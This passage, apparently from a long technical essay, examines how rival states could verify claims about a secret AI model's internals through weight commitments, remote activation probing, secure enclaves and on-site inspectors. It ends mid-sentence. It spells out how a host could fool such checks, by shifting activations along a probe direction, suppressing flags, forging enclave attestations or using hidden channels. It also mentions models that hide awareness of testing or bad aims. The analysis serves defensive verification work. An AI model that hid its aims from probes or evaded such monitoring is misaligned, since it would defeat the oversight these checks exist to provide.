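The taps can remain very simple because they only capture evidence and don't evaluate it. They can use fixed circuits, which give a hacker very little to attack. The complicated analysis happens later, on a small sample, in a room that is easier to guard than a whole data centre. The inspecting state can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheating host would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

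The design also doesn't require a chip that both states trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and managed only extremely minimal chips. In his design, each state relies on its own computer, and the shared parts are simple optical components, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light to both sides. A state can even use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. The state's own small computer gives those chips the input but not the host's claimed output, so they can't fake a match.

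In the running example, the result could include the committed hash of the model that reproduced the sampled traffic. If the inspecting state had tested the model with that hash, its test would apply to the model that produced the traffic. The draft covers rules for how states use and train AI, but the sealed room can run any agreed program, so in principle it could also run the probe.

The host would take a considerable risk, because its weights would enter a computer that its rival had built. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter. A malicious computer could also send one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the agreement would need a limit on faults. For the much larger group of monitored servers, he thinks it is realistic to reduce the capacity of hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to zero. At four bytes per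 token, one kilobit per second would carry about 30 tokens a second, enough for a secret conversation but not for a large undeclared service.

So far, only parts of this exist. The software from Karvonen and colleagues and from Ong and colleagues is public, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check untrusted machines during a real training run. Amodo, a British hardware firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article also describes a testbed of H100 servers at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes both its failures and its successes.

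The complete system is still a design. Researchers have built a device that strips hidden signals out of network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need a hard-wired version, which doesn't exist. Cankaya also lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power the sealed room, and how a device could raise an alarm that the host couldn't suppress.

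### Models that nobody declared

A commitment cannot reveal a model the host never declared. On monitored servers, an undeclared model would generate traffic that no committed weights could reproduce, and a large enough sample would probably include some of that traffic. Cankaya also suggests making the host fill a server's spare memory with random data and then answer questions about that data, which would leave little room for a hidden model.

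None of this works at a site the inspecting state doesn't know about. The 1 TB model in the running example would fit on two servers with eight H200 chips each, so a secret copy would be easy to house. Training a new model of that size takes far more computing power and is harder to hide, but a host could secretly retrain a declared model with much less. One rule Cankaya considers would require commitments to every checkpoint during training. That would make it harder to pass off a new copy as an old one, but if a host broke the rule at a hidden site, inspectors would have no commitment to check.

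Finding such a site depends on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. Amodo likewise recommends combining technical checks with intelligence and whistleblowers. In the meantime, the two states can at least word the claim accurately. They can test the claim that "the model with this hash shows unspoken awareness in 6.5% of the transcripts", but a claim about "the host's most capable model" could refer to a model that the inspecting state has never heard of.

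## Remote access to activations on the host's servers

In the simplest cooperative arrangement, the weights stay on the host's servers. The inspecting state writes an experiment and sends it over a network, and the servers run it on the model and return the results. Academic researchers already study open models this way, so most of the software exists, but those researchers have had little reason to suspect the people who run the servers.

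### How an experiment runs on somebody else's model

Large open models are free to download but expensive to run. A group led from Northeastern University built two tools to get round this. NNsight is a programming library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) is a service that runs those experiments on shared computers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with the open model Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher sets three internal values in one layer to 10, and the model continues with "lie". The experiment runs as follows:

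1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that names places in the model and lists operations to carry out there. The code doesn't run yet. NNsight records it as an intervention graph, which is a map of the operations and their connections to the model. A "getter" copies a value out of the model's computation, and a "setter" puts a changed value back in.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
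3. NDIF runs the prompt through the model and carries out the operations when the computation reaches the named places.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The researcher never holds the weights and doesn't have to hold the activations either. An older service called Petals sends activations to the user's computer, which edits them and sends them back. NDIF does the editing and any further arithmetic on the server, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found much faster. A host would have a different reason to want this, since an egress rule could then keep the activations on its servers. In the running example, the graph would need one getter, at layer 60. The server would apply the probe and return only a flag.

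NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list. These rules mainly stop users who share a model from interfering with each other. They would not be enough against a hostile user, because someone who can set activations can work out weights indirectly. Much of a model consists of matrices that multiply lists of activations. If the user sets a matrix's input to 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the output is the matrix's first column. Repeating this for every position gives the whole matrix. The host could prevent this by allowing only agreed steering directions at agreed strengths. A cap on output would limit how much the user could extract if that restriction failed.

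A smaller problem is that the researcher needs the names of the model's parts to write the code, and a full list of those names describes the architecture. The host could publish a single name for the agreed reading point and hide the rest.

NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to support the same system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

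Setting up such a service doesn't take a large laboratory. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran on one server with eight graphics chips. Over six weeks in 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries used it to study models with up to 70 billion weights. They liked it, but downloads of activations were slow and models occasionally froze. The team also got the core software working on AMD chips instead of Nvidia ones, with small changes to the code that runs the models. A host could probably build its own service from public instructions, without relying on the inspecting state's hardware.

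### Reading and steering a trillion-weight model

The UK's AI Security Institute built a faster tool, vLLM-Lens, as a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens*, a user can send a prompt with a request for the activations at chosen layers. The user can also supply a steering vector and specify the layers, token positions and strength at which to add it. vLLM processes many requests together, so the plug-in tracks which tokens belong to which request and applies each steering vector only to the tokens of the request that included it.

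The developers timed the tool on a model with 30 billion weights, recording one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 replies. The tool was about 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, 11 times as fast as the NNsight version they tested and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, another popular tool. Recording the activations made vLLM only about 20% slower. The developers ran the comparison on the computers they had tuned their tool for, which may exaggerate its advantage. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched its speed on one chip but took 1.9 times as long on four.

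Computing time is no obstacle to a remote check. On 16 Nvidia H100 chips, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, as does the model in the running example. At that rate, the example's 20,500 transcripts (10,000 test transcripts, 10,000 ordinary ones and 500 known cases) would take about four hours.

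vLLM-Lens is less flexible than NNsight. It works only with the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. For rivals this is an advantage, since the host has fewer functions to examine for loopholes. However, the plug-in sends complete lists of activations back to the user, so the host would have to add a step that calculates the probe's score on the server.

### Which level of access the running example needs

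Outside evaluators and AI companies often disagree about what "access" means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to work.

- **AL1** is black-box access. Evaluators can query the model, read its written reasoning and test versions without safety training. They receive the system prompt and basic facts about training, and have at least 20 working days.
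- **AL2** adds some grey-box access, such as the probabilities of output tokens and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. Evaluators also learn the settings used to generate replies and how the developer ran its own tests.
- **AL3** is white-box access. Evaluators can read and change activations, and they receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 working days.

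The running example could count as either AL2 or AL3 access. Charnock and colleagues list viewing internal activations as a grey-box method, but their descriptions of the access levels don't mention activations until AL3. Hurel and colleagues adapted the three levels and put selected activations at AL2. Their AL3 includes the weights, which the original AL3 doesn't list. If a host promised "AL3 access" without saying whose definition it meant, its rival might expect a copy of the model.

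| Task in the running example | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading layer 60 with the host's probe | AL3 | AL2 |
| Fitting a new probe at layer 60 | AL3 | AL2 |
| Steering at layer 60 | AL3 | AL3 |

The inspecting state can fit a new probe with the same level of access it needs to use the host's probe. The server runs the model on the inspecting state's own labelled examples, reads the activations at the same layer, and builds the probe from them. This requires neither the weights nor gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights during training. However, fitting a new probe takes more runs and sends more of the inspecting state's secrets through the host's server.

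None of the three tasks requires the training data or internal reports that come with AL3. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can mix levels, giving deep access to the model but little information about it. Two rival states would do better to list the permitted operations, such as "read layer 60 at the last token before the reply", than to agree on a level.

### What evaluators ask for and what the EU promises

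In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI argued that outside evaluators should have the same access as a company's own evaluators. Apollo's main reason is that a model may recognize it is being tested without saying so, which black-box tests miss. Safety training may also teach a model to hide a bad aim without removing it. Activations can still show the aim, and Apollo thinks training suppresses such signals less easily than it suppresses words.

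Apollo therefore proposes access parity, under which outside evaluators would receive access functionally equivalent to what a company's internal evaluators relied on. The company could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

Between states, this rule would mean, for example, that a host that bases a claim on a probe at layer 60 would have to let the inspecting state run its own probe there. But a host that never looks inside its model would owe no access to the internals, so hosts might do less interpretability work or keep quiet about the work they do. Apollo also has in mind companies that want a credible safety assessment and can hold evaluators to a contract, and neither assumption holds between rival governments.

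The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, comes closest to an official standard. It says that evaluation teams should have "adequate access", including activations, gradients and raw output scores "as appropriate". Independent evaluators should get the same access, but a company can go without them if its model is about as safe as an approved one, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The company must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these evaluators' test runs without their permission.

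"As appropriate" gives companies wide discretion. Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as AL1, which includes no access to internals. They also wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The 2026 conference paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states that developers will not grant access to internal computations because doing so could expose trade secrets.

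The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This means re-running the host's analysis, which is the weakest of the three kinds of reproduction. An agreement that used this definition would not entitle the inspecting state to use its own prompts or derive its own probe.

Since then, evaluators have begun asking to work inside AI companies instead of asking for better remote access. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but judged that they gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. If companies are this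 cautious with evaluators they chose themselves, a host state will probably offer a rival much less access.

### If the host alters the results

The host owns the machine that calculates the result, so it can send back any number it likes. In the running example, an honest host reports about 988 flags among the 10,000 test transcripts, which gives a corrected rate of 6.5%. If the host reports 620 flags instead, the corrected rate is 1.6%. A commitment to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the host can run the right model correctly and then change the number it reports.

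The host also sees every query. Encryption protects the transcripts in transit, but the server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. The host could run the test privately and see the result before deciding what to report. The EU's rule against analysing test runs would forbid this, but the inspecting state could not tell whether the host had obeyed it. If the host disliked the result, it could claim that the server had crashed. The occasional freezes in the eDIF pilot suggest that this excuse would be believable, so an agreement should limit the number of failed runs.

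Some consistency checks, which follow from the arithmetic of probes, would make cheating harder. I don't expect any one of them to settle whether the host is cheating.

**Repeated queries.** A server that invents numbers at random will contradict itself. The inspecting state can send the same transcript several times, mixed in with others, and see whether the score changes by more than rounding allows. It can also send two probes and their sum, because the scores before adding the constants must satisfy

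*(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + w₂·h*.

A careful host can pass both checks. It alters the activations of each transcript once, keeps the altered list and calculates every answer from it. If it wants to lower the score by *c*, it can use

*h′ = h − c·w / (w·w)*,

which gives *w·h′ = w·h − c*. Take the two-number probe from earlier, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −2.5, which gave the activation (2.5, 1) a score of 1.5. With *c* = 2, the activation becomes (1.7, 1.4) and the score falls to −0.5, so the flag disappears. In a list of 16,384 numbers, the change to each one can be very small.

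**Planted queries.** The inspecting state can mix the 500 known cases and the 10,000 ordinary transcripts with the test transcripts, without labels. The server then can't report a separate count for each of the three sets, so it returns one flag per transcript, and the inspecting state sorts the flags by set at home. The output is about 2.6 kB instead of five bytes.

If the host hides a third of all flags at random, the share of test transcripts flagged falls from 9.9% to 6.6%, but the measured false positive rate also falls, from 5% to 3.3%, and the measured true positive rate falls from 80% to 53%. The corrected rate is still 6.5%, and the low true positive rate would look suspicious. To change the result, the host has to treat the test transcripts differently from the others. It can read them all, and if the ordinary transcripts are real coding sessions and the rest are staged scenarios,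 a language model could sort them quickly. The check therefore depends on how well the inspecting state can make the three sets look alike.

**Agreement between activations and outputs.** A model calculates its reply from its activations, so the two should be consistent. At the final layer, the log-odds formula given earlier relates them exactly. The inspecting state can work out the formula's 16,384 coefficients from about 16,384 prompts, then check that the formula holds for further prompts. This would expose invented activations, but it would also give the inspecting state a small part of the weights.

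Layer 60 is harder to check because 40 more layers separate it from the output, and tracing the calculation through them requires their weights. The inspecting state could instead train classifiers on the returned activations to predict things it can already see, such as the language of a transcript or the first word of the reply. Made-up activations would fail this test, but genuine activations with a small change along *w* would probably pass, since the change leaves nearly all the other information intact.

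The host can aim that change precisely only if it knows the probe. The inspecting state could keep its probe secret by taking the 330 MB of last-token activations home and scoring them there, but the host would then have to accept the disclosure of whatever the raw activations reveal. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because the host has its own probe for the same concept. Suppose the secret probe had the same length as the host's and a cosine of 0.37 with it, like Noël's differently framed probes. A change along the host's probe direction that lowered the host's score by *c* would then lower the secret probe's score by 0.37*c*. The two probes would disagree more than before, but disagreement alone wouldn't prove tampering, because probes can also disagree on unaltered activations.

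A host that makes small, consistent changes along the right direction could therefore pass all of these checks. The inspecting state can catch it only if somebody recalculates the answers from the weights. The host could first publish a hash of all its answers, before the inspecting state chooses which ones to re-run. If the host had removed flags from 368 of the 20,500 transcripts, a random sample of 200 would have a 97% chance of including at least one altered transcript. The re-run would have to be done on a machine whose results the host could not alter.

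## Running the analysis inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates. This is meant to prevent the people operating the computer from reading or altering what happens inside. The host could run the analysis in an enclave on its own premises without seeing the transcripts, and the inspecting state could rely on the result without seeing the weights. Both depend on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the software that the enclave has loaded.

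### How an enclave run works

The signature relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains. The manufacturer also issues certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from one of its genuine chips. In the running example, a run would go as follows:

1. The two states agree on a program that loads the weights, reads layer 60, applies the probe and writes out three counts. Each state builds the program from the same source code and checks that it gets exactly the same file.
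2. A computer starts the program in an enclave. The chip hashes each layer of software before that layer runs, from the firmware up to the analysis itself.
3. Each state sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the combined hash, the random numbers and a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. Each state checks the report. If it is correct, the host encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key, and the inspecting state does the same with its transcripts. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
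5. The enclave compares the weights with the host's published commitment and runs the analysis.
6. The enclave releases the three counts, with a signed statement linking them to the hashes of the weights, transcripts and program. It then erases its memory and shuts down.

The combined hash is called a measurement. If *m* is the measurement so far and *L* is the next piece of software, the new measurement is

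*m′ = H(m ‖ H(L))*,

where *H* is the hash function and *‖* means joining two strings end to end. A change to any piece of software changes every later measurement, so the states need to compare only the last one. The random numbers stop the host from presenting an old report. The public key ensures that the encrypted data go to the enclave in the report and not to some other machine.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. For example, *Double Blind Evals* describes an enclave that runs a remote-login service, through which an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed its report. A program could also copy its inputs to another computer. The two states have to read the code to find such problems.

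Both states can read the code without seeing each other's data. The inspecting state can keep a probe secret by supplying its coefficients as encrypted input, along with the transcripts. It can also supply the labelled examples for a new probe as encrypted input, since the instructions for fitting a probe are not secret.

The code that runs a model reveals its architecture, so an inspecting state that reads the code learns some of what the host wanted to hide. If the inspecting state doesn't read it, the code could pass altered activations to the probe, and the attestation would still be valid. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) leaves open whether developers can keep such details private without weakening the audit. One partial solution is to publish general-purpose code and load the width, the number of layers and similar settings as encrypted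 data. This would hide those settings, but the published code would still reveal any new kind of layer.

The host can also switch the machine off. But if the enclave encrypts the counts so that the two states can only open them together, the host would have to switch it off without knowing the result, unlike with ordinary remote access.

### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software called PySyft, ran a first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. The pilot used GPT-2, a small open model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

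Each organisation also provided a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, then ran the code on the actual model and questions and sent the result to the researcher.

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, with everybody on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Two rival governments would need far longer to agree, since each would have to search the other's code for deliberate traps. Some participants wanted a simpler sign that the result was sound, like the padlock icon in a web browser. That might suit partners, but rivals would need to see the details of the checks.

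The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2. Trask and colleagues say that a realistic audit would have to hide parts of it, and suggest NNsight as one way to do so. OpenMined itself says the 2024 test didn't reach the central goal of having two organisations protect material that was actually confidential.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports two pilot evaluations of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. The auditing institute AVERI ran the first with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

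Google's main aim was to keep test questions away from the people who train its models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the company had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. An outside evaluator can check an attestation, unlike those promises.

Google owned the model and ran the enclaves on its own cloud, as a host state would if it kept an enclave on its own premises. But Google had little reason to attack its own hardware. The pilots therefore show that the procedure works between willing partners, but they don't show whether it would withstand attacks by a hostile operator.

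Both pilots also tested only what the models wrote, and neither involved reading a model's activations or trying to reproduce an interpretability finding. An enclave can run a probe as easily as a set of exam questions, but nobody has published a case in which two organisations used an enclave to probe a secret model.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the closest test of interpretability. It used vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's tool for reading and steering activations, on GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips with their enclave protection switched on. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the tool took 33–38% longer to run than it did without the protection. They work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service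 Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

An enclave slows ordinary use of a model much less. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. The graphics chip runs at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between it and the main processor.

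Generating a token takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor. To save time, vLLM normally records the sequence of instructions once and replays it with one instruction per token. vLLM-Lens can't copy activations out during a replay, so it turns recording off, and the processor has to send every instruction separately across the encrypted link. The table shows how much time enclave protection added in each case.

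| How the model ran | Timings published in full | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, with recording | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without recording or the tool | 33.1% | Not given |
| With vLLM-Lens | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The first column of results appears to be for a different model, which would explain the range of 33–38%. Turning the recording off accounts for most of the overhead in that column, and the tool adds only about five points.

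These percentages don't include the slowdown from turning off the recording. In the timings published in full, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens alone and 2.168 seconds with both vLLM-Lens and protection, nearly five times as long as normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers being read, which in the running example would be one layer out of 100.

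Speed is no obstacle even without that improvement. The earlier estimate of four hours for the 20,500 transcripts already assumed vLLM-Lens, so an overhead of 33–38% raises it to about five and a half hours. The example's model needs two servers, which is a larger difficulty. Trask and colleagues warn that when many protected chips work together, the timing of traffic between them could reveal proprietary details, and they call for research on this.

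The test measured speed on a model that anyone can download, and neither side had a secret to protect. It is unclear from the published account whether anyone compared a probe's scores inside and outside the enclave. This comparison would be easy to run on an open model and would show whether the enclave changes the scores.

A full system would also need an agreed way for the analysis program to request activations without revealing how the model is built. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" architecture with three parts. Confidential computing, the general name for enclave technology, protects the model and the test. A standard interface gives evaluators analytical signals without the raw weights. An egress system limits what information can leave.

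In the running example, the interface might accept the request "score this probe at reading point A" and return a number to the program inside the enclave. The inspecting state wouldn't need to know that point A was layer 60 of 100. The ICML paper also describes three ways to divide trust among the participants. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface for evaluations is still a design that has to be built and tested.

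### Linking the result to the model in use

An enclave can also produce evidence about a model's history and later use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage procedure for preparing a model, auditing it and serving it to users. The attestations from the preparation and the audit go into a public log.

In the first stage, an enclave compresses a model and certifies that the compressed version came from the original, which a hash alone can't prove. In the second, an enclave runs the audit and ties the result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the data. In the third, the audited model answers users from inside an enclave, and each reply carries an attestation that it came from that model. A host that ran its public service this way would find it harder to test one model and deploy another to the public, although it could still use a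 different model elsewhere.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protected graphics chips couldn't yet work together on one model. The eight-chip GLM-5.1 test suggests that they now can, so the prototype's cost is a poor guide to what an audit would cost today.

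*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to training, fine-tuning and evaluation on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. For an evaluation, the signed statement includes hashes of the model, the test data and the score. The user can add new kinds of statement by writing a short program that hashes the right inputs and outputs. For the running example, that program would also hash the probe.

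Their method handles data too large for the enclave's memory, which matters for findings about features. The 50 million tokens considered earlier produce 1.6 TB of activations from layer 60, and an enclave would have to keep most of these on an ordinary disk while it trained a dictionary. A dishonest operator could change the data on the disk between the moment the program hashed them and the moment it used them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. If *dᵢ* is record number *i*, the combined hash is

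*h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)*,

with the multiplication done modulo a very large prime number. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the program can read the records in random order, as training usually requires. Including each record's number exposes an operator who swaps two records.

Hashing took about 2.3 milliseconds per record, or 47 seconds for 20,500 transcripts. The added time in the evaluation experiments ranged from 0.13% to 11.24%, not counting the enclave's own overhead. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, and the training experiment used GPT-2, so nobody has shown that the method works for a model with a trillion weights spread over several servers.

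Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program for checking security protocols to prove that an attacker couldn't forge the evidence under their stated assumptions, including that the chips are trustworthy and that there are no physical attacks.

### When the operator is the adversary

Enclaves protect a customer from software on someone else's computer, such as a cloud operator's management system. This protection depends on the operator keeping intruders away from the hardware and not tampering with it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that commercial enclave services are largely joint products of chip makers and cloud operators, which makes trusting the operator reasonable in business. But if a host state runs the enclave, the operator itself may try to cheat.

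Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built equipment for physical attacks on enclaves from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They say a hobbyist could do the same. With physical access to a server, they extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves. They could then forge attestations for Intel's enclaves, using a machine whose security status was fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's check while running programs without any protection.

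A host that could do this could read the inspecting state's transcripts, substitute a tamer model and report any count it liked. The results would still carry a valid signature, so the inspecting state would see nothing wrong.

The chip makers don't promise to prevent this. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix existing processors with an update, and expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

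Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious operator read and change the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the researchers told AMD in August 2025 and that AMD has issued fixes. A small group of people therefore knew how to defeat the enclaves about eight months before the public did. An intelligence service that found such a flaw might keep it secret for years.

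Mistakes in the surrounding software can also make an enclave insecure, even if the chip is sound. Before WhatsApp launched an AI feature that processes messages in enclaves, its owner Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One flaw let an insider add harmful code after the hardware had taken its measurement. Another let an attacker who had broken into one enclave keep reusing its old attestation.

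Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four others, and left the remaining eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits regards the problems as gaps in this system's implementation rather than basic flaws in enclaves, but expects other systems to have similar gaps. These gaps occurred even though Meta is a large company that wanted its system to be secure. A host that wanted to cheat could leave such a gap on purpose and call it an accident if the inspecting state noticed.

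What a successful attack would achieve depends on who carries it out:

| Who breaks the enclave | What it could do |
|---|---|
| The host | Read the transcripts and any secret probe, substitute a model, falsify the counts |
| The inspecting state | Copy the weights and learn the architecture |
| A neutral operator | Any of these, for itself or on behalf of either state |

The machine's location therefore determines which state takes the greater risk. The weights are fairly safe on the host's premises, but the result is only as trustworthy as the host. If the machine is on the inspecting state's premises instead, that state can trust the result, but the host could lose its model. Few hosts would accept that risk when the equipment for an attack costs less than $1,000.

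### Who made the chips

The company that makes a chip could do as much damage as the people who operate it. Gloria Z calls the origin of the chips' keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Anyone who holds a manufacturer's keys, or can get the manufacturer to certify new ones, can produce valid attestations for an enclave that doesn't exist.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the United States were the host, China would have to believe that Washington couldn't obtain those keys by law, pressure or theft. If China were the host, it would have less to fear from false attestations, but it would have to load its weights into chips that were designed in the inspecting state and might contain a hidden way to leak them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protection for graphics chips, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.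 China therefore couldn't easily rule out a back door.

Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced enclave technology for AI chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But American inspectors would have as much reason to doubt an attestation certified by Huawei as China would have to doubt one certified by an American chipmaker.

The same study suggests that if the parties don't trust the manufacturer, a verifier they choose might take over approving software, with the manufacturer's old keys revoked. This would keep the manufacturer from approving a doctored program later, but it wouldn't remove a back door already built into the chip. The two states would also still have to agree on the verifier.

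### Guards, paired chips and joint inspection

The most direct defense against physical attacks is to guard the machine. Chuang and colleagues note that some enclave services have begun to verify where their hardware is, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. Two states could do the same with a short list of approved chips, but they would have to guard the chips from delivery, because a host that extracted a key before the guards arrived could keep using it.

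A neutral country could provide the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a data centre that both sides trust, and warns that building confidence in it might take years of joint work. The two states would have to worry about every company that contributed to the chips, including the memory makers. The host would also have to send its weights abroad, where a single failure could expose them to a third country as well as to its rival. A jointly guarded room on the host's own site, like the one in MIRI's design, would avoid this transfer.

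The second reply is to run the analysis twice, on chips from each side, and accept the result only if the two agree. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of enclave makes results more trustworthy but secrets less safe. Suppose each enclave has a probability *q* of being broken, and the two fail independently. To forge a result, an attacker has to break both, which has probability

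*q²*.

To steal the weights, breaking either one is enough, with probability

*1 − (1 − q)²*.

If *q* is 10%, the chance of a forgery falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%. Failures are also unlikely to be accidental when the chips come from rival countries. Each state has to assume that its rival can break chips made in the rival's own country, so the host would in effect be loading its weights into a machine that the rival understands better than the host does.

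A back door in the chip might be acceptable if the chip had no way to send the weights out. In a sealed room with no network connection and no output except the 37 bits of the three counts, the chip could read the weights but couldn't transmit them. It could store them, so the host would have to keep or destroy the machine afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly raises the possibility that several layers of ordinary security could be enough even if the chips are insecure. Paired chips make more sense inside such a room than in two separate data centres.

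The room would then be the main protection for the weights, and the enclaves would be a second barrier. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view of enclaves in general. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) finds that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certification, but still adds significant protection when combined with other measures. A host that got past the guards, or a guard who took a bribe, would still have to defeat the enclave to get the weights.

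The third and least developed reply is joint inspection of the chips. The two states could examine the design and watch the manufacturing, but Gloria Z observes that this only moves the need for trust from the manufacturer to the inspector. A government that couldn't send its own experts would have to trust someone else's findings. Even its own experts might miss a small change among billions of transistors.

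Gloria Z is more hopeful about open chip designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anybody can study. Open processors are far slower than the best AI chips, but an open chip could do the measuring and signing while a faster one ran the model. The states would still need to check that the factory had followed the published design, and the faster chip would still have access to the weights.

A more ambitious idea is to build verification into new AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a device to act as a trusted third party between states, in an enclosure strong enough to resist a determined government. If only a few such chips were available, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests reserving them for evaluations of finished models. The running example would suit them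 because it needs only two servers for less than a day. These chips are still a proposal. With today's hardware, the inspecting state could not trust the attestation without its own people beside the machine.

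## Sending inspectors to run the analysis on site

Inspectors beside the machine can watch for the physical tampering that an enclave cannot prevent. They can choose the computer that runs the test, watch the host's staff load the weights, and object immediately if something looks wrong. But the host has to let a rival's experts into a building that contains a copy of its model.

### A visit from start to finish

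Governments have practised this kind of visit with nuclear warheads. In June 2009, British and Norwegian experts acted out the verified dismantling of a bomb, which the two governments describe in a working paper, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010). Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the host state and Britain played the inspecting state. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. A visit for the running example could borrow many of their procedures:

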